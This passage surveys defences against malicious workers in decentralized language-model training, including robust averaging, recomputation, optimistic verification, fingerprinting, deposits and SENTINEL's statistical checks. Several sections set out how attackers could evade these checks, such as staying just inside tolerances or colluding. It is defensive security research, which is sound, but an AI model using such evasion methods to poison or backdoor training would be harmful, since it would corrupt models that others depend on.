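They also found that median-like rules can fail without any attackers. If honest gradients are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their mean is 0, but with an odd number of workers Krum and the median always return +1 or −1. On a set of handwritten digits where half the examples came from one class and a quarter from another, models trained with these rules learned only those two of the ten classes.

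According to the paper, this problem is likely in language tasks because their gradients often contain rare but large values. Suppose only one of eight replicas processes a passage with an unusual word. The gradients for that word's weights are large on that replica and near zero on the other seven, so the median is near zero and the model hardly learns the word. Centred clipping keeps part of that replica's contribution.

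### Where these defences stand on language models

The most thorough recent test is *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026). Workers send their momentum vectors to a server, which averages them in pairs and then takes the geometric median of those averages, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The result goes into Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of each weight matrix.

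In the most direct test of the geometric median, 20 honest and 5 malicious workers trained an image classifier with 11 million weights on CIFAR-10. Before each attack, the malicious workers tried out four forged messages on the geometric median and chose among them. Accuracy with a plain average fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. With the geometric median it fell from 88.1% to 36.5%, so the rule gave only partial protection against attackers who could query it. Against milder attacks, a plain average did at least as well as the geometric median.

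Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Under four attacks, training with Muon gave lower perplexity than training with either of two simpler optimizers. All three used the same robust averaging, so the comparison is better evidence about Muon than about the averaging.

Other recent experiments on language models start from finished models and adapt them to classification:

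- *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) applied a trimmed mean while 16 participants fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Four malicious participants did hardly more harm than two, but six did noticeably more.
- *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tested a defence on models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, again for sorting texts by topic.

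Researchers disagree about how far the methods can scale. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) lists very large models as a limitation of the whole approach, because the guarantees weaken as the number of weights grows. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that strongly limits an attacker's influence and whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the input. In the paper's experiments, the rule neutralized many known attacks with little loss of accuracy.

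None of these experiments covers the kind of run that open networks now carry out. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters from scratch in 40 days. That model is more than 200 times the size of the TinyStories model. The run, organized by Pluralis Research, also used pipeline parallelism, so contributors exchanged activations and activation gradients, which robust averaging does not check.

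### Why the rules do not transfer to signals between stages

Robust averaging works for parameter gradients because the replicas all estimate the same quantity, whereas their activations represent different texts. If replica 3 of stage 5 is processing a recipe and replica 4 a court ruling, their activations should differ, and a median of all eight replicas' activations would not represent any of the texts. If stage 6 received that median in place of the recipe's activations, the last stage would still compare the resulting predictions with the recipe.

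Training also has no step where correct activations could outvote a false one. Each set of activations goes to one worker at the next stage, which needs it before it can start. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that someone has to check each signal as it passes from stage to stage. Several replicas could produce comparable activations by processing the same passages, but that would duplicate the computation.

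Robust averaging can still repair some of the damage afterwards. In the three-weight model, a false activation of 10 left stage 3 with seven gradients of −1 and one of 80. The median and Krum both return −1. The same holds at the other two stages, so either rule would have kept the attack from affecting the update.

This works only while most of the rows stay clean. Even with an honest majority at every stage, cascades from several stages can corrupt most of the microbatches, and a rule that picks the largest cluster then has no reliable majority to pick.

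Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore treat the two defences as complementary. Their checks cover the signals between stages, and they leave dishonest averaging to the older methods. To test whether both could run together, they trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on web text with three of the eight replicas at each stage malicious, keeping their checks on and replacing the plain average with Krum or Bulyan.

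| Run on the same web text | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 3.840 |
| Attacked, with checks and plain average | 3.827 |
| Attacked, with checks and Krum | 3.873 |
| Attacked, with checks and Bulyan | 3.883 |

The robust rules raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with the plain average, or about 5% higher perplexity. The difference is probably real, since the final loss varied by less than 0.01 when the team repeated two of its other experiments with different random seeds.

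The malicious workers in this test falsified activations and activation gradients but did not tamper with the averaging. The result therefore shows that the checks are compatible with Krum and Bulyan, but not how well either rule would protect a language model against false parameter gradients. The original proofs would not guarantee that protection here either, because with eight replicas they cover at most two malicious workers for Krum and one for Bulyan, and the experiment had three.

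## The case for recomputing workers' results

A stage's output depends only on its input and its weights. Anyone who has both can repeat the computation and check whether a worker did it. Advocates of recomputation argue that no other method can show this. Robust averaging compares replicas with each other, and a statistical check compares a signal with earlier ones, so both can only show whether a result looks plausible.

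Suppose stage 2 in the three-weight model receives 1, has the weight 1, and sends 1.05. If honest activations on other texts range from 0.8 to 1.2, then 1.05 looks normal. A verifier who recomputes the output gets 1 × 1 = 1 and sees that 1.05 is false.

Recomputing a result in full takes as much work as producing it, so most research on recomputation looks for ways to repeat less of the work. It also has to deal with honest machines that get slightly different results from the same computation.

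### What a stage can compare its input with

The argument for recomputation in pipelines comes from the early study of attacks that flipped the signs of activations. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, the conference version of that study, that most people who start a decentralized run have the resources for only one pipeline. Each stage then has a single worker, so the next stage has no other output to compare with that worker's.

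Running more pipelines would take more machines and help little, because activations depend on the text being processed. Pipelines also need more checks than data-parallel training, where the server checks once per step. A 16-stage pipeline makes 30 exchanges per step, 15 in each direction, and an attacker may tamper with any of them.

### Duplicated layers

Lu and colleagues give every stage a copy of its predecessor's layers, so that it can redo the predecessor's work. In the forward pass, stage 3 checks stage 2 as follows:

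1. Stage 2 sends stage 3 its input as well as its output.
2. Stage 3 runs that input through its copy of stage 2's layers and compares the result with the output it received.
3. Stage 1 also sends its output directly to stage 3, which compares it with the input that stage 2 reported.

In the three-weight model, a malicious stage 2 that sends 10 instead of 1 must also report its input. If it reports the true input, 1, stage 3 computes 1 × 1 = 1 and raises an alert. If it reports an input of 10, that matches its output of 10 and passes the second step, but the third step exposes it because stage 1 sent 1.

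An alert does not identify the faulty stage. Stage 2 may have sent false values, stage 3 may have raised a false alarm, or stage 1 may have sent different values to the two of them. Lu and colleagues therefore add a trusted central server that relays all the signals. Stage 1 sends its output only once, so only stages 2 and 3 remain suspects. The server routes the batch around both, and the step continues without their layers. Skipping layers in this way comes from stochastic depth, a training method that leaves out randomly chosen layers.

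Lu and colleagues reason that this scheme detects every manipulation, but they did not measure this separately. They also assume that an attacker controls only one stage at a time. If two neighbouring workers collude, the one that should raise the alert can stay silent.

The test of the whole system involved fine-tuning four existing models, each split over six machines with several types of GPU. A middle stage flipped the sign of its activations in half the iterations. The table gives the final perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the corresponding loss in brackets.

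| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million weights | 41 (3.72) | 3,564 (8.18) | 35 (3.55) |
| BLOOM, 560 million | 122 (4.81) | 3,985 (8.29) | 62 (4.12) |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 53 (3.98) | 2,435 (7.80) | 37 (3.60) |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 103 (4.63) | 3,077 (8.03) | 53 (3.96) |

The defended models did better than the unattacked models, and Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping layers reduced overfitting. According to their preprint, however, they had switched off dropout, a common protection against overfitting that sets randomly chosen values to zero, because the duplicated layers would otherwise have given different results. This made the unattacked models a weak baseline, so the results show that the defence undid the damage, but not that it improves training.

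Skipping also worked better than the simpler remedy of discarding an attacked step and repeating it, giving a lower training loss at most points of the run. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2019 to 2022 and the experiments did not train them from scratch.

### The price of repeating everything

If every worker also repeats its predecessor's work, half of the network's computation goes into checking. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate the effect on a network of 320 workers, with 160 training the model and 160 repeating their work. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that were flagged.

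| Method | F1 score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | 100% | 6,483 |
| Statistical checks | 89.5% | 12,966 |

At these speeds, the team's usual experiment of half a billion tokens would take about 21 hours with duplication and 10.5 hours without it. The team never ran a duplicated system, so it estimated the speed of one by halving the speed of its own method. It also accepted the claim that duplication detects manipulation perfectly.

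Duplicating each computation may take more than twice the compute in practice, because when two workers disagree, someone has to do the computation a third time to find out who is wrong. Two workers who collude can also evade the check by reporting the same false result.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier can save most of this cost by repeating only a random share *p* of the results. A worker that falsifies *k* results escapes with probability

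(1 − p)ᵏ.

If each result has a *p* = 1% chance of being checked, a worker that falsifies 10 results has a 90% chance of going undetected, and one that falsifies 300 has a 5% chance. A worker that never does any work is caught after about 100 results on average. Spot checks therefore suit operators who want payment for idle machines, since they have to cheat often to save much.

The worker must not know in advance which results the verifier will repeat, or it could cheat on all the others. Usually, the worker has to commit to its results before the sample is drawn. The verifier also needs the exact input and weights that the worker used. In SWARM parallelism, the trainer node already has the input, but the weights change with every update, so someone must either store old versions or check the results before the next update.

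Proof-of-Learning, an early scheme, had verifiers repeat only the parts of a run that changed the weights most, on the theory that honest steps change them little. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) say in *Verde* that such methods lack rigorous guarantees and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on them.

### Recomputing only what is disputed

Optimistic verification accepts results by default and recomputes work only if a participant objects or an audit selects it. In Arun and colleagues' version, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers and accepts the model if they all return the same one. If they don't, a referee with little computing power determines who is wrong. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company building an open market for machine-learning computation.

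The method depends on hashes, which are short codes computed from files of any size. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so two providers can compare models of many gigabytes by exchanging a few dozen bytes.

If two runs start from the same weights and end with different ones, a binary search can find the first step where they differ. The referee compares the two runs' hashes from the middle of the run, moves to the first half if they differ and to the second half if they agree, and repeats this until one step is left. For a run of 8,000 steps, this takes 13 rounds. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this approach for ordinary programs in 2013.

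Arun and colleagues replace the binary search with fewer rounds and more hashes in each. With 20 hashes per round, the search through 8,000 steps could go like this:

1. Each provider saves its state every 400 steps and sends the 20 hashes. They first differ at step 2,800, so the dispute began after step 2,400.
2. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. These first differ at step 2,460.
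3. They rerun the last 20 steps and send a hash for each one. The first difference is at step 2,453.

Each provider has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the run. Saving more states shortens the reruns but takes more storage. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 saved copies of the weights take a few hundred gigabytes. A hundred copies take a few terabytes and reduce the rerun to about 1%.

Even one step of a large model needs a powerful machine, so instead of repeating step 2,453, the referee continues the search inside it. The step is a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, the providers send a hash that covers its inputs and its output. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ and asks both for the details. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about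 an input, the referee checks it against the earlier hashes, on which both agreed. The referee has to run the operation itself only if they agree on the inputs but differ on the output.

Suppose the two providers are training the three-weight model. They agree that stage 2 received 1 and that b is 1, but one reports an output of 1 and the other reports 10. The referee multiplies 1 by 1 and rejects the second provider. In a real model, this last operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the whole model.

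The method guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest, but the referee accepts a false one if all of them are dishonest. In *Verde*, a short summary for general readers, Gensyn rejects two simpler arrangements. Having a trusted party repeat every task would cost too much, and a list of approved suppliers would exclude the many small ones the network is meant to attract.

The client still pays for at least two full runs, but Arun and colleagues estimate that proving cryptographically that a computation was correct takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Proving a single forward pass of a network with 125 million weights takes over a minute.

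### Why honest machines disagree

A hash comparison works only if honest machines produce exactly the same bits, and they usually do not. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

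Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. GPUs add them in parallel, in an order that depends on the number of cores, the memory and the software, so two honest workers with different GPUs get slightly different results. The hashes of those results are completely different, so each worker looks dishonest to the other. The duplicated layers of Lu and colleagues have the same problem. A stage that checks whether two results are equal needs either hardware that rounds in the same way or a tolerance for small differences.

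Arun and colleagues remove the differences with RepOps, software that computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds the terms of each entry in the same order. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer than ordinary training on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. Two providers each training the model this way on A100s would use about 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run.

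RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers, although most large models train partly in 16-bit formats, and it guarantees identical results only for programs that run on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues leave data and pipeline parallelism to future work, because the machines would also have to combine their results in a fixed order. The method therefore does not yet cover training runs in which strangers hold different stages of the model.

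Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a different solution in 2024. As Arun and colleagues describe it, a provider computes in 64-bit precision, rounds to 32 bits, and records how it rounded the borderline cases. A second machine that follows the same record should get identical results. Training took only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but the records took up 18 megabytes per step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The method fails if a discrepancy grows large enough to affect the digits that are kept.

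### Replaying with a tolerance

A verifier can also accept small differences if it knows how large a difference an honest worker can produce. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for companies that pay an outside provider to adapt an existing model to their needs.

The company publishes the starting model, the data, their order, the random seeds and every other setting, so the run is fully determined except for rounding. The provider trains and saves its state at regular intervals, say every 2,000 steps. It then commits to all the saved states by posting a code on a blockchain. After the code is posted, a public random number selects some of the intervals. A committee replays each selected interval from its saved starting state and compares the result with the provider's saved endpoint.

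The committee computes the gradient at its own endpoint and at the provider's, using the same batch, and looks at how the differences are distributed over the individual weights. It does this rather than compare the weights directly because, according to Su and colleagues, clipping and scaling can shrink the trace that a manipulation leaves in the weights, and a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few of them.

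To find out which differences are normal, the team ran honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They set the tolerance at three times the largest difference they observed at each point of the distribution. Without the tripling, the tolerance rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With it, the highest rejection rate was 1.1%, which occurred when the team applied a tolerance calibrated on one dataset to training on another.

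Su and colleagues tested four ways the provider could cheat: leaving out one of ten microbatches, reusing an old gradient, secretly computing in 16-bit precision, and altering part of the input. They tried each on a language model with 4 billion parameters, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. The committee's test rejected every falsified interval and no honest one, usually by a factor of more than a thousand.

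A harder test used a provider that knows the limit and stays just inside it while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. This attack changed 86 of 100 selected predictions of the language model without any check, and none with the limit in place. A Proof-of-Learning-style check, which measures the distance between the weights, also stopped the attack when the committee could examine every step. With 2,000 steps between saved states, that check let all 100 changes through, because its tolerance has to grow with the rounding differences that build up over a longer interval.

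Su and colleagues also tested whether a client could notice such an attack from the finished model alone. The attacker succeeded on all ten targets, yet the image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. This supports the view that a client has to check the training itself.

For a run of a million steps that trained 25 million of the model's weights, having five committee members audit 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computation. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

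In the tests of the four simple attacks, the team examined every interval, but a 5% audit covers one in twenty. A provider that falsifies 100 of a run's 500 intervals has less than a 0.4% chance of passing such an audit, while one that falsifies a single interval has a 95% chance.

### A fingerprint at every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the gaps between audited intervals. Its method lets researchers prove to outsiders that a model came from the data and procedure they declared. The method records something about every step but replays only 1% of them.

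At each step, a program on the trainer's machine records hashes of the data and the optimizer state, and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, so nobody can swap the weights between steps unnoticed. The program then uses the record to decide whether to replay the step, through a calculation the trainer cannot predict. The replay runs on the same machine, which avoids discrepancies caused by different hardware.

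The program fingerprints each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed set of random vectors, which takes far less computation than hashing all the weights. The fingerprint can miss a change only if the change's effects cancel out in every product, which requires altering many weights. If a row has 1,000 weights and the program uses 10 vectors, a change to that row that the fingerprint misses must alter at least 11 weights. When the program replays a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, and this check is more likely to catch a change to many weights than a change to a few.

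In the worst case this guarantee is still very weak. In a model with 100 million weights, a change to 11 of them that escapes the fingerprint has about a one-in-a-billion chance of detection at any step. Liu and Sharma rely on experiments to show that such changes are of little use to an attacker. They searched for changes to a model of the same size that would alter its behaviour on selected texts without changing the fingerprint. Every change that meaningfully affected the outputs also changed the fingerprint.

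With 1% of steps replayed, the method was almost certain to detect substituted, added or omitted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long with the method and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

This low overhead depends on a strong assumption. The recording program runs on the machine of the trainer it is supposed to check, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it because they have obscured its code. The method also covers only one trainer's complete run, not the activations and gradients that strangers send each other.

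### When the check comes after the update

Spot checks and disputes save computation by examining a result after other workers have used it. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks damage a run within a few steps. At a sampling rate of 1%, a worker that sends false activations at every step has a 37% chance of going undetected for 100 steps.

Expelling a worker does not repair the weights its false results have already damaged. The remaining workers must roll back to weights and optimizer states saved before the first false result and repeat the steps since then.

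A rollback requires matching saved states for all the stages, and it discards the honest work done since then. The verifier also has to know how far to go back. If an audit catches a false result at step 900, the worker may have started sending false results at step 890 or at step 300. Someone has to replay the worker's earlier results to find out, or the run must return to a state that is certainly clean.

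Attackers can exploit rollbacks. If 24 malicious workers take turns and each forces a rollback of 100 steps, the run loses 2,400 steps, nearly half of a 5,000-step experiment. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, the stages avoid rollbacks by checking each signal before using it, but this requires repeating all the work.

The optimistic schemes are not designed to rescue a run in progress. If a provider fails an audit under the rules of Su and colleagues, the client keeps its money but has no usable model. This may be acceptable for a client with a single supplier, since it can hire another. But in a shared run, one worker's false results destroy the work of hundreds of others.

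### Deposits and penalties

Supporters of optimistic verification reply that audits do not have to catch every false result if cheating is unprofitable. Each provider puts down a deposit, and loses both the deposit and its fee if an audit finds a false result.

Su and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be. Let *R* be the fee, *L* the penalty, *p* the chance that an audit catches the cheating, and *e* the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest provider. *S* is the computing cost that the cheater saves, and *V* is any private benefit it gains if the false result goes through. Honest work pays better when

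(p − e) × (R + L) > S + (1 − p) × V.

Suppose a job has a fee of $100 and computing costs of $80, spread over 500 intervals. An audit of 5% of the intervals catches a single false one with *p* = 5%, and *e* is 0.5%. A lazy provider that skips one interval saves 16 cents. Without any deposit, the left side is $4.50, so the risk of losing the fee is enough to deter the provider. Skipping more intervals saves more, but *p* also rises quickly.

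Deterring a provider with another motive takes a much larger penalty. If it values a successful manipulation at $1,000, for example because someone pays it to plant a backdoor, the penalty must exceed about $21,000. A saboteur may value the failure of a run far more highly, or may not care about money. Su and colleagues state that their scheme assumes economically rational participants.

More auditing allows smaller deposits. For their own example, with saved states every 2,000 steps, they calculate the following:

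| Share of intervals audited | Added computation | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

Deposits also make it expensive to return under a new name after an expulsion, which is otherwise easy in a network that anyone can join. But they burden honest participants too. At a false-rejection rate of 0.5%, an honest provider with a $493 deposit loses about $2.50 per job on average, and volunteers with one consumer GPU may not have several hundred dollars to lock up.

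## The case for statistical checks on every exchanged signal

A verifier that recomputes stage 2's output can detect the difference between 1.05 and 1, but an error that small hardly affects training. If one of eight replicas in the three-weight model sends 1.05 forward instead of 1, the average gradient of c changes from −1 to −0.9997 and the average gradient of a changes from −1 to −0.994. If the replica sends 10, both average gradients become positive.

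Advocates of statistical checks argue that a manipulation large enough to ruin a run is also large enough to stand out, so a verifier can compare each signal with what workers normally send instead of repeating the work. This comparison takes little enough computation to run on every signal as it arrives, whereas spot checks find a false result only after other workers have used it. Small manipulations will pass these checks, so the argument depends on them doing little harm, a claim Dolatabadi and colleagues defend with a theorem and experiments.

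SENTINEL is the most detailed proposal for statistically checking signals in pipelines. It measures how far each signal lies from a running average, compares that distance with recent distances for honest signals, and bans workers whose signals are repeatedly abnormal.

### Verifiers and running averages

SENTINEL places a trusted verifier between each pair of neighbouring stages. Workers send their activations and activation gradients to the verifier, which checks them and passes them on. The verifier needs neither a GPU nor a copy of any stage's weights.

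For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations and another of the activation gradients. It updates the first one as follows:

m_t = β × m_{t−1} + (1 − β) × (h₁ + … + h₈)/8

Here h₁ to h₈ are the activations the eight replicas send at step t, and the verifier leaves out any it has flagged. With β = 0.9, the value used for activations, the newest step makes up a tenth of the average, and steps more than 22 back make up about a tenth in total. For activation gradients β is 0.8, so the average follows recent changes more closely. Each average has as many entries as one signal, 12.6 million in the grid experiments.

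As noted earlier, an average of activations from a recipe and a court ruling represents neither text. This is a problem for robust averaging, which would pass the average on as a result, but not for SENTINEL, which uses it only as a reference point for measuring distances. Honest activations don't have to be close to the average, as long as they usually lie at similar distances from it.

The verifier compares the signals of step t with the average from step t−1, so a false signal cannot influence the reference for its own test. Suppose seven replicas send 1 and one sends 10. The honest replicas deviate by 1.125 from the current average of 2.125, but by 0 from a previous average of 1.

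SENTINEL starts with a warm-up in which only honest workers take part, so that the averages have a trustworthy starting value before the checks begin. The warm-up lasts 1,000 steps in most of the experiments.

### Four measures of distance

The verifier measures the distance between a signal h and the running average m in four ways.

- **Mean absolute difference** is the average of |hᵢ − mᵢ| over all entries. It catches signals of the wrong size, such as random numbers far larger than an ordinary activation gradient.
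- **Normalized Euclidean distance** first rescales both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then averages the squared differences. The result equals 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two vectors. It ignores size and catches signals with the wrong pattern.
- **Sign flip ratio** is the share of entries whose sign differs from that of the average. It gives a tiny entry as much weight as a large one, so it registers reversed signs that barely change the other measures.
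- **Sliced Wasserstein distance** compares how the values are distributed. It projects both signals onto random directions, sorts the projected values, and averages the differences between values of the same rank. It catches signals whose values are too uniform or too spread out.

A four-number signal shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose the running average is (2, −1, 1, −2). The last column compares the sorted values directly, without random projections, to keep the arithmetic short.

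| Signal | Mean absolute difference | Normalized Euclidean | Sign flips | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1, −2, 3, −2) | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Ten times too large: (10, −20, 30, −20) | 18.5 | 0.36 | 0% | 18.5 |
| Signs reversed: (−1, 2, −3, 2) | 3.5 | 3.64 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Copy of the average: (2, −1, 1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Scaling a signal doesn't change the normalized distance or the signs, and reversing the signs doesn't change the Wasserstein distance. The verifier flags a signal if any of the four distances is abnormal, which makes evasion harder but also gives an honest worker four chances to be flagged by accident at each check.

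### How the verifier sets its limits

Normal distances differ from stage to stage and change as training proceeds, so Dolatabadi and colleagues do not fix the limits in advance. For every stage and measure, the verifier stores the distances of unflagged signals over the last 100 steps, which is up to 800 values for eight replicas. It finds their median q₂ and their quartiles q₁ and q₃, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the distances lie. It flags a signal with distance Γ if

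|Γ − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁).

The statistician John Tukey proposed a similar rule for outliers in the 1970s, usually with k = 1.5. Quartiles work well here because a few extreme values hardly move them. The rule also flags signals that are suspiciously close to the average. This matters for the last row of the table, since a worker could skip its computation and send something close to the running average.

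With k fixed at 1.5, the verifier would flag far too many honest workers. If honest distances followed a normal distribution, about 4% would fall outside the limits. Eight replicas and four measures make 32 tests per stage, so the verifier would raise more than one false flag per stage, on average, in every step.

The verifier therefore adjusts k at every step. It calculates the share of stored distances that the current limits would flag. If the share exceeds a target, it multiplies k by a number slightly above 1 and recalculates, up to ten times. If the share is far below the target, it narrows the limits in the same way. Finally, it keeps the limits at least a set percentage from the median, so that an unusually quiet period does not make them too tight.

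The table gives the settings for two of the models that the team trained.

| Setting | 0.6B model, activations | 0.6B model, gradients | 1.2B model, activations | 1.2B model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β in the running average | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Starting value of k | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Target share of false alarms | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Factor for widening | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
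| Factor for narrowing | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Minimum distance from the median | 15% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

One outlier among 800 stored distances is 0.125% of them, which exceeds both targets for the smaller model. That model's limits therefore tend to settle near the most extreme honest distances of the last 100 steps. The limits adapt automatically, but the team chose the settings in the table through preliminary runs on each configuration, and the targets differ widely. Anyone who wants to use SENTINEL on a much larger model would have to find suitable settings before strangers join.

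### One threshold, worked through

Suppose the stored mean absolute differences for one stage are 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.10. The median is 1.00, and the quartiles are 0.95 and 1.05, which are 0.10 apart. With the starting value k = 1.5, the limits are 0.85 and 1.15.

All eight distances lie inside, so the verifier narrows the limits. It multiplies k by 0.9 four times, which brings k to 0.98 and the limits to 0.902 and 1.098. Now 0.90 and 1.10 lie outside, so the narrowing stops. The limits must be at least 15% of the median away from the median, so the verifier moves them back to 0.85 and 1.15.

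With these limits, the verifier treats the four signals from the earlier table as follows:

| Signal | Distance | Distance from the median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0 | Passes |
| Copy of the average | 0 | 1.0 | One violation |
| Signs reversed | 3.5 | 2.5 | One violation |
| Ten times too large | 18.5 | 17.5 | Immediate ban |

The last signal lies more than 100 times the permitted 0.15 from the median, which SENTINEL classifies as a severe deviation. A signal with a distance of 1.12 would pass, whether or not the worker was honest.

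### Bans and forgiveness

The verifier counts one violation for each step in which it flags a worker, and bans the worker at the fifth violation. After 100 consecutive steps without a flag, it reduces the count by one. It bans a worker immediately only for a severe deviation.

Honest workers need this leniency. If the gradient limits for the 0.6-billion-parameter model met their target exactly, each of the four measures would flag an honest worker in 0.1% of steps, and together they would flag it about once in 250 steps. Without forgiveness, a typical honest worker would reach five violations after about 1,250 steps and be removed well before the end of a 5,000-step run.

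The same rule lets a worker send one mildly abnormal signal, follow it with 100 steps of normal ones to reset its count to zero, and repeat this indefinitely. This would do little damage, though, because SENTINEL limits how much a flagged signal can change the update.

### Replacing tainted gradients

A SENTINEL verifier passes a flagged activation on to the next stage, and the later stages process it as usual. In the backward pass, the verifiers then send every worker in that activation's row the running average of the activation gradients instead of the real gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues call such rows tainted. All workers keep computing at their normal pace, so a malicious worker gets no sign that a verifier has flagged it.

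In the three-weight model, a false activation of 10 from stage 2 caused stage 1 to receive a gradient of 8 instead of the correct −1. If the verifier replaces the 8 with a running average of −1, stage 1 computes the same gradient it would have computed without the attack.

The repair is less complete for stages after the attacker, because they still hold the false activation. If a fourth stage followed stage 3, stage 3 would also receive its activation gradient from a verifier. It would multiply the substituted −1 by its false input of 10 and get a gradient of −10 for c. An honest row gives −1, and the unprotected row gave 80. The contribution would be too large but have the right sign, and the average over eight replicas would be −2.1 instead of 9.1.

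The replacement is also only an average of recent steps, so it contains no information about the text in the tainted row. That is tolerable while few rows are tainted and the other replicas supply useful gradients. The team considered sending zeros instead but expected them to stall training in the affected row. It left finding a better substitute to future work.

When a worker falsifies an activation gradient rather than an activation, the later stages have already finished their part correctly, so the verifiers replace the falsified gradient with the running average only for workers at earlier stages.

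### Protecting honest workers from blame

When a verifier flags a signal, it notifies the verifiers at all later stages so that honest workers caught in the cascade aren't banned. Those verifiers label further anomalies in that row "tainted by upstream", count no violations for the row in that step, and keep its signals out of their running averages and stored distances. When the false signal is an activation gradient, the verifiers at earlier stages do the same.

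This protects only workers that come after the first flag. Suppose a malicious worker at stage 5 shifts its activations so that their distance changes by 10%, within the 15% limit, and each later stage multiplies that deviation by 1.2. The deviation reaches 12% at stage 6, 14.4% at stage 7 and 17.3% at stage 8, where the verifier flags an honest worker. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this danger, and their notifications do not remove it. If this happened at every step, the honest worker at stage 8 would be removed after five steps while the attacker remained.

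Honest workers can also be wrongly blamed when the model changes so quickly during training that many workers at one stage exceed their limits together. If the verifier flags more than half of a stage's remaining workers in one step, it treats the deviation as a natural shift. It clears the flags, leaves the gradients unchanged and lets the running average follow the new values. This rule relies on an honest majority, since attackers who make up less than half of a stage cannot trigger it alone.

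However, malicious workers might trigger the more-than-half test if the verifier also flags some honest workers. With eight workers, the test requires at least five flags. If three workers are malicious and two honest ones exceed their limits by chance in the same step, the verifier clears all five and lets the attack through. The published pseudocode could also lead to bans on honest workers. It applies the test only after counting violations and issuing bans, and clearing the flags reverses neither. A natural shift that lasted several steps could therefore get honest workers banned, unless the actual software handles this differently.

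### The version for SWARM parallelism

In SWARM parallelism, trainer nodes already carry every signal from one stage to the next, so Dolatabadi and colleagues use them as verifiers, which adds no communication between workers. They estimate that a trainer node costs about $0.15 an hour on a rented CPU machine. A machine with a GPU large enough for one stage of a 4-billion-parameter model costs about $1.21 an hour. At these prices, the 32 trainer nodes in their experiment would cost roughly $5 an hour, and 128 of these GPU machines would cost roughly $155.

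The workers in this experiment also compressed their signals 25-fold, from 1,024 numbers per token to about 41. The trainer nodes check the compressed numbers because a malicious worker would falsify those. The checks skip one extra entry per token, which encodes the token itself, because it varies too much between batches.

Each trainer node sends a microbatch of four passages through all 16 stages and keeps its own running averages for each of them. Since it gets only one signal at a time from a stage, its formula has no average over replicas:

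m_t = β × m_{t−1} + (1 − β) × h_t

The trainer nodes do not communicate directly with each other. They synchronize their averages once, at the end of the warm-up, and then proceed independently.

Trainer nodes share violation counts through the same directory that lists available workers, because each node receives few signals from any single worker. A step in the experiment used 128 microbatches, so each of the 32 trainer nodes handled about four, and each of a stage's eight workers handled about 16. If every trainer node kept its own count, a malicious worker could collect four violations from each node, or 128 in all, without a ban. With a shared count, a worker that falsifies everything can reach the limit within a single step. The first trainer node to detect that the count has passed the limit records the ban for all of them.

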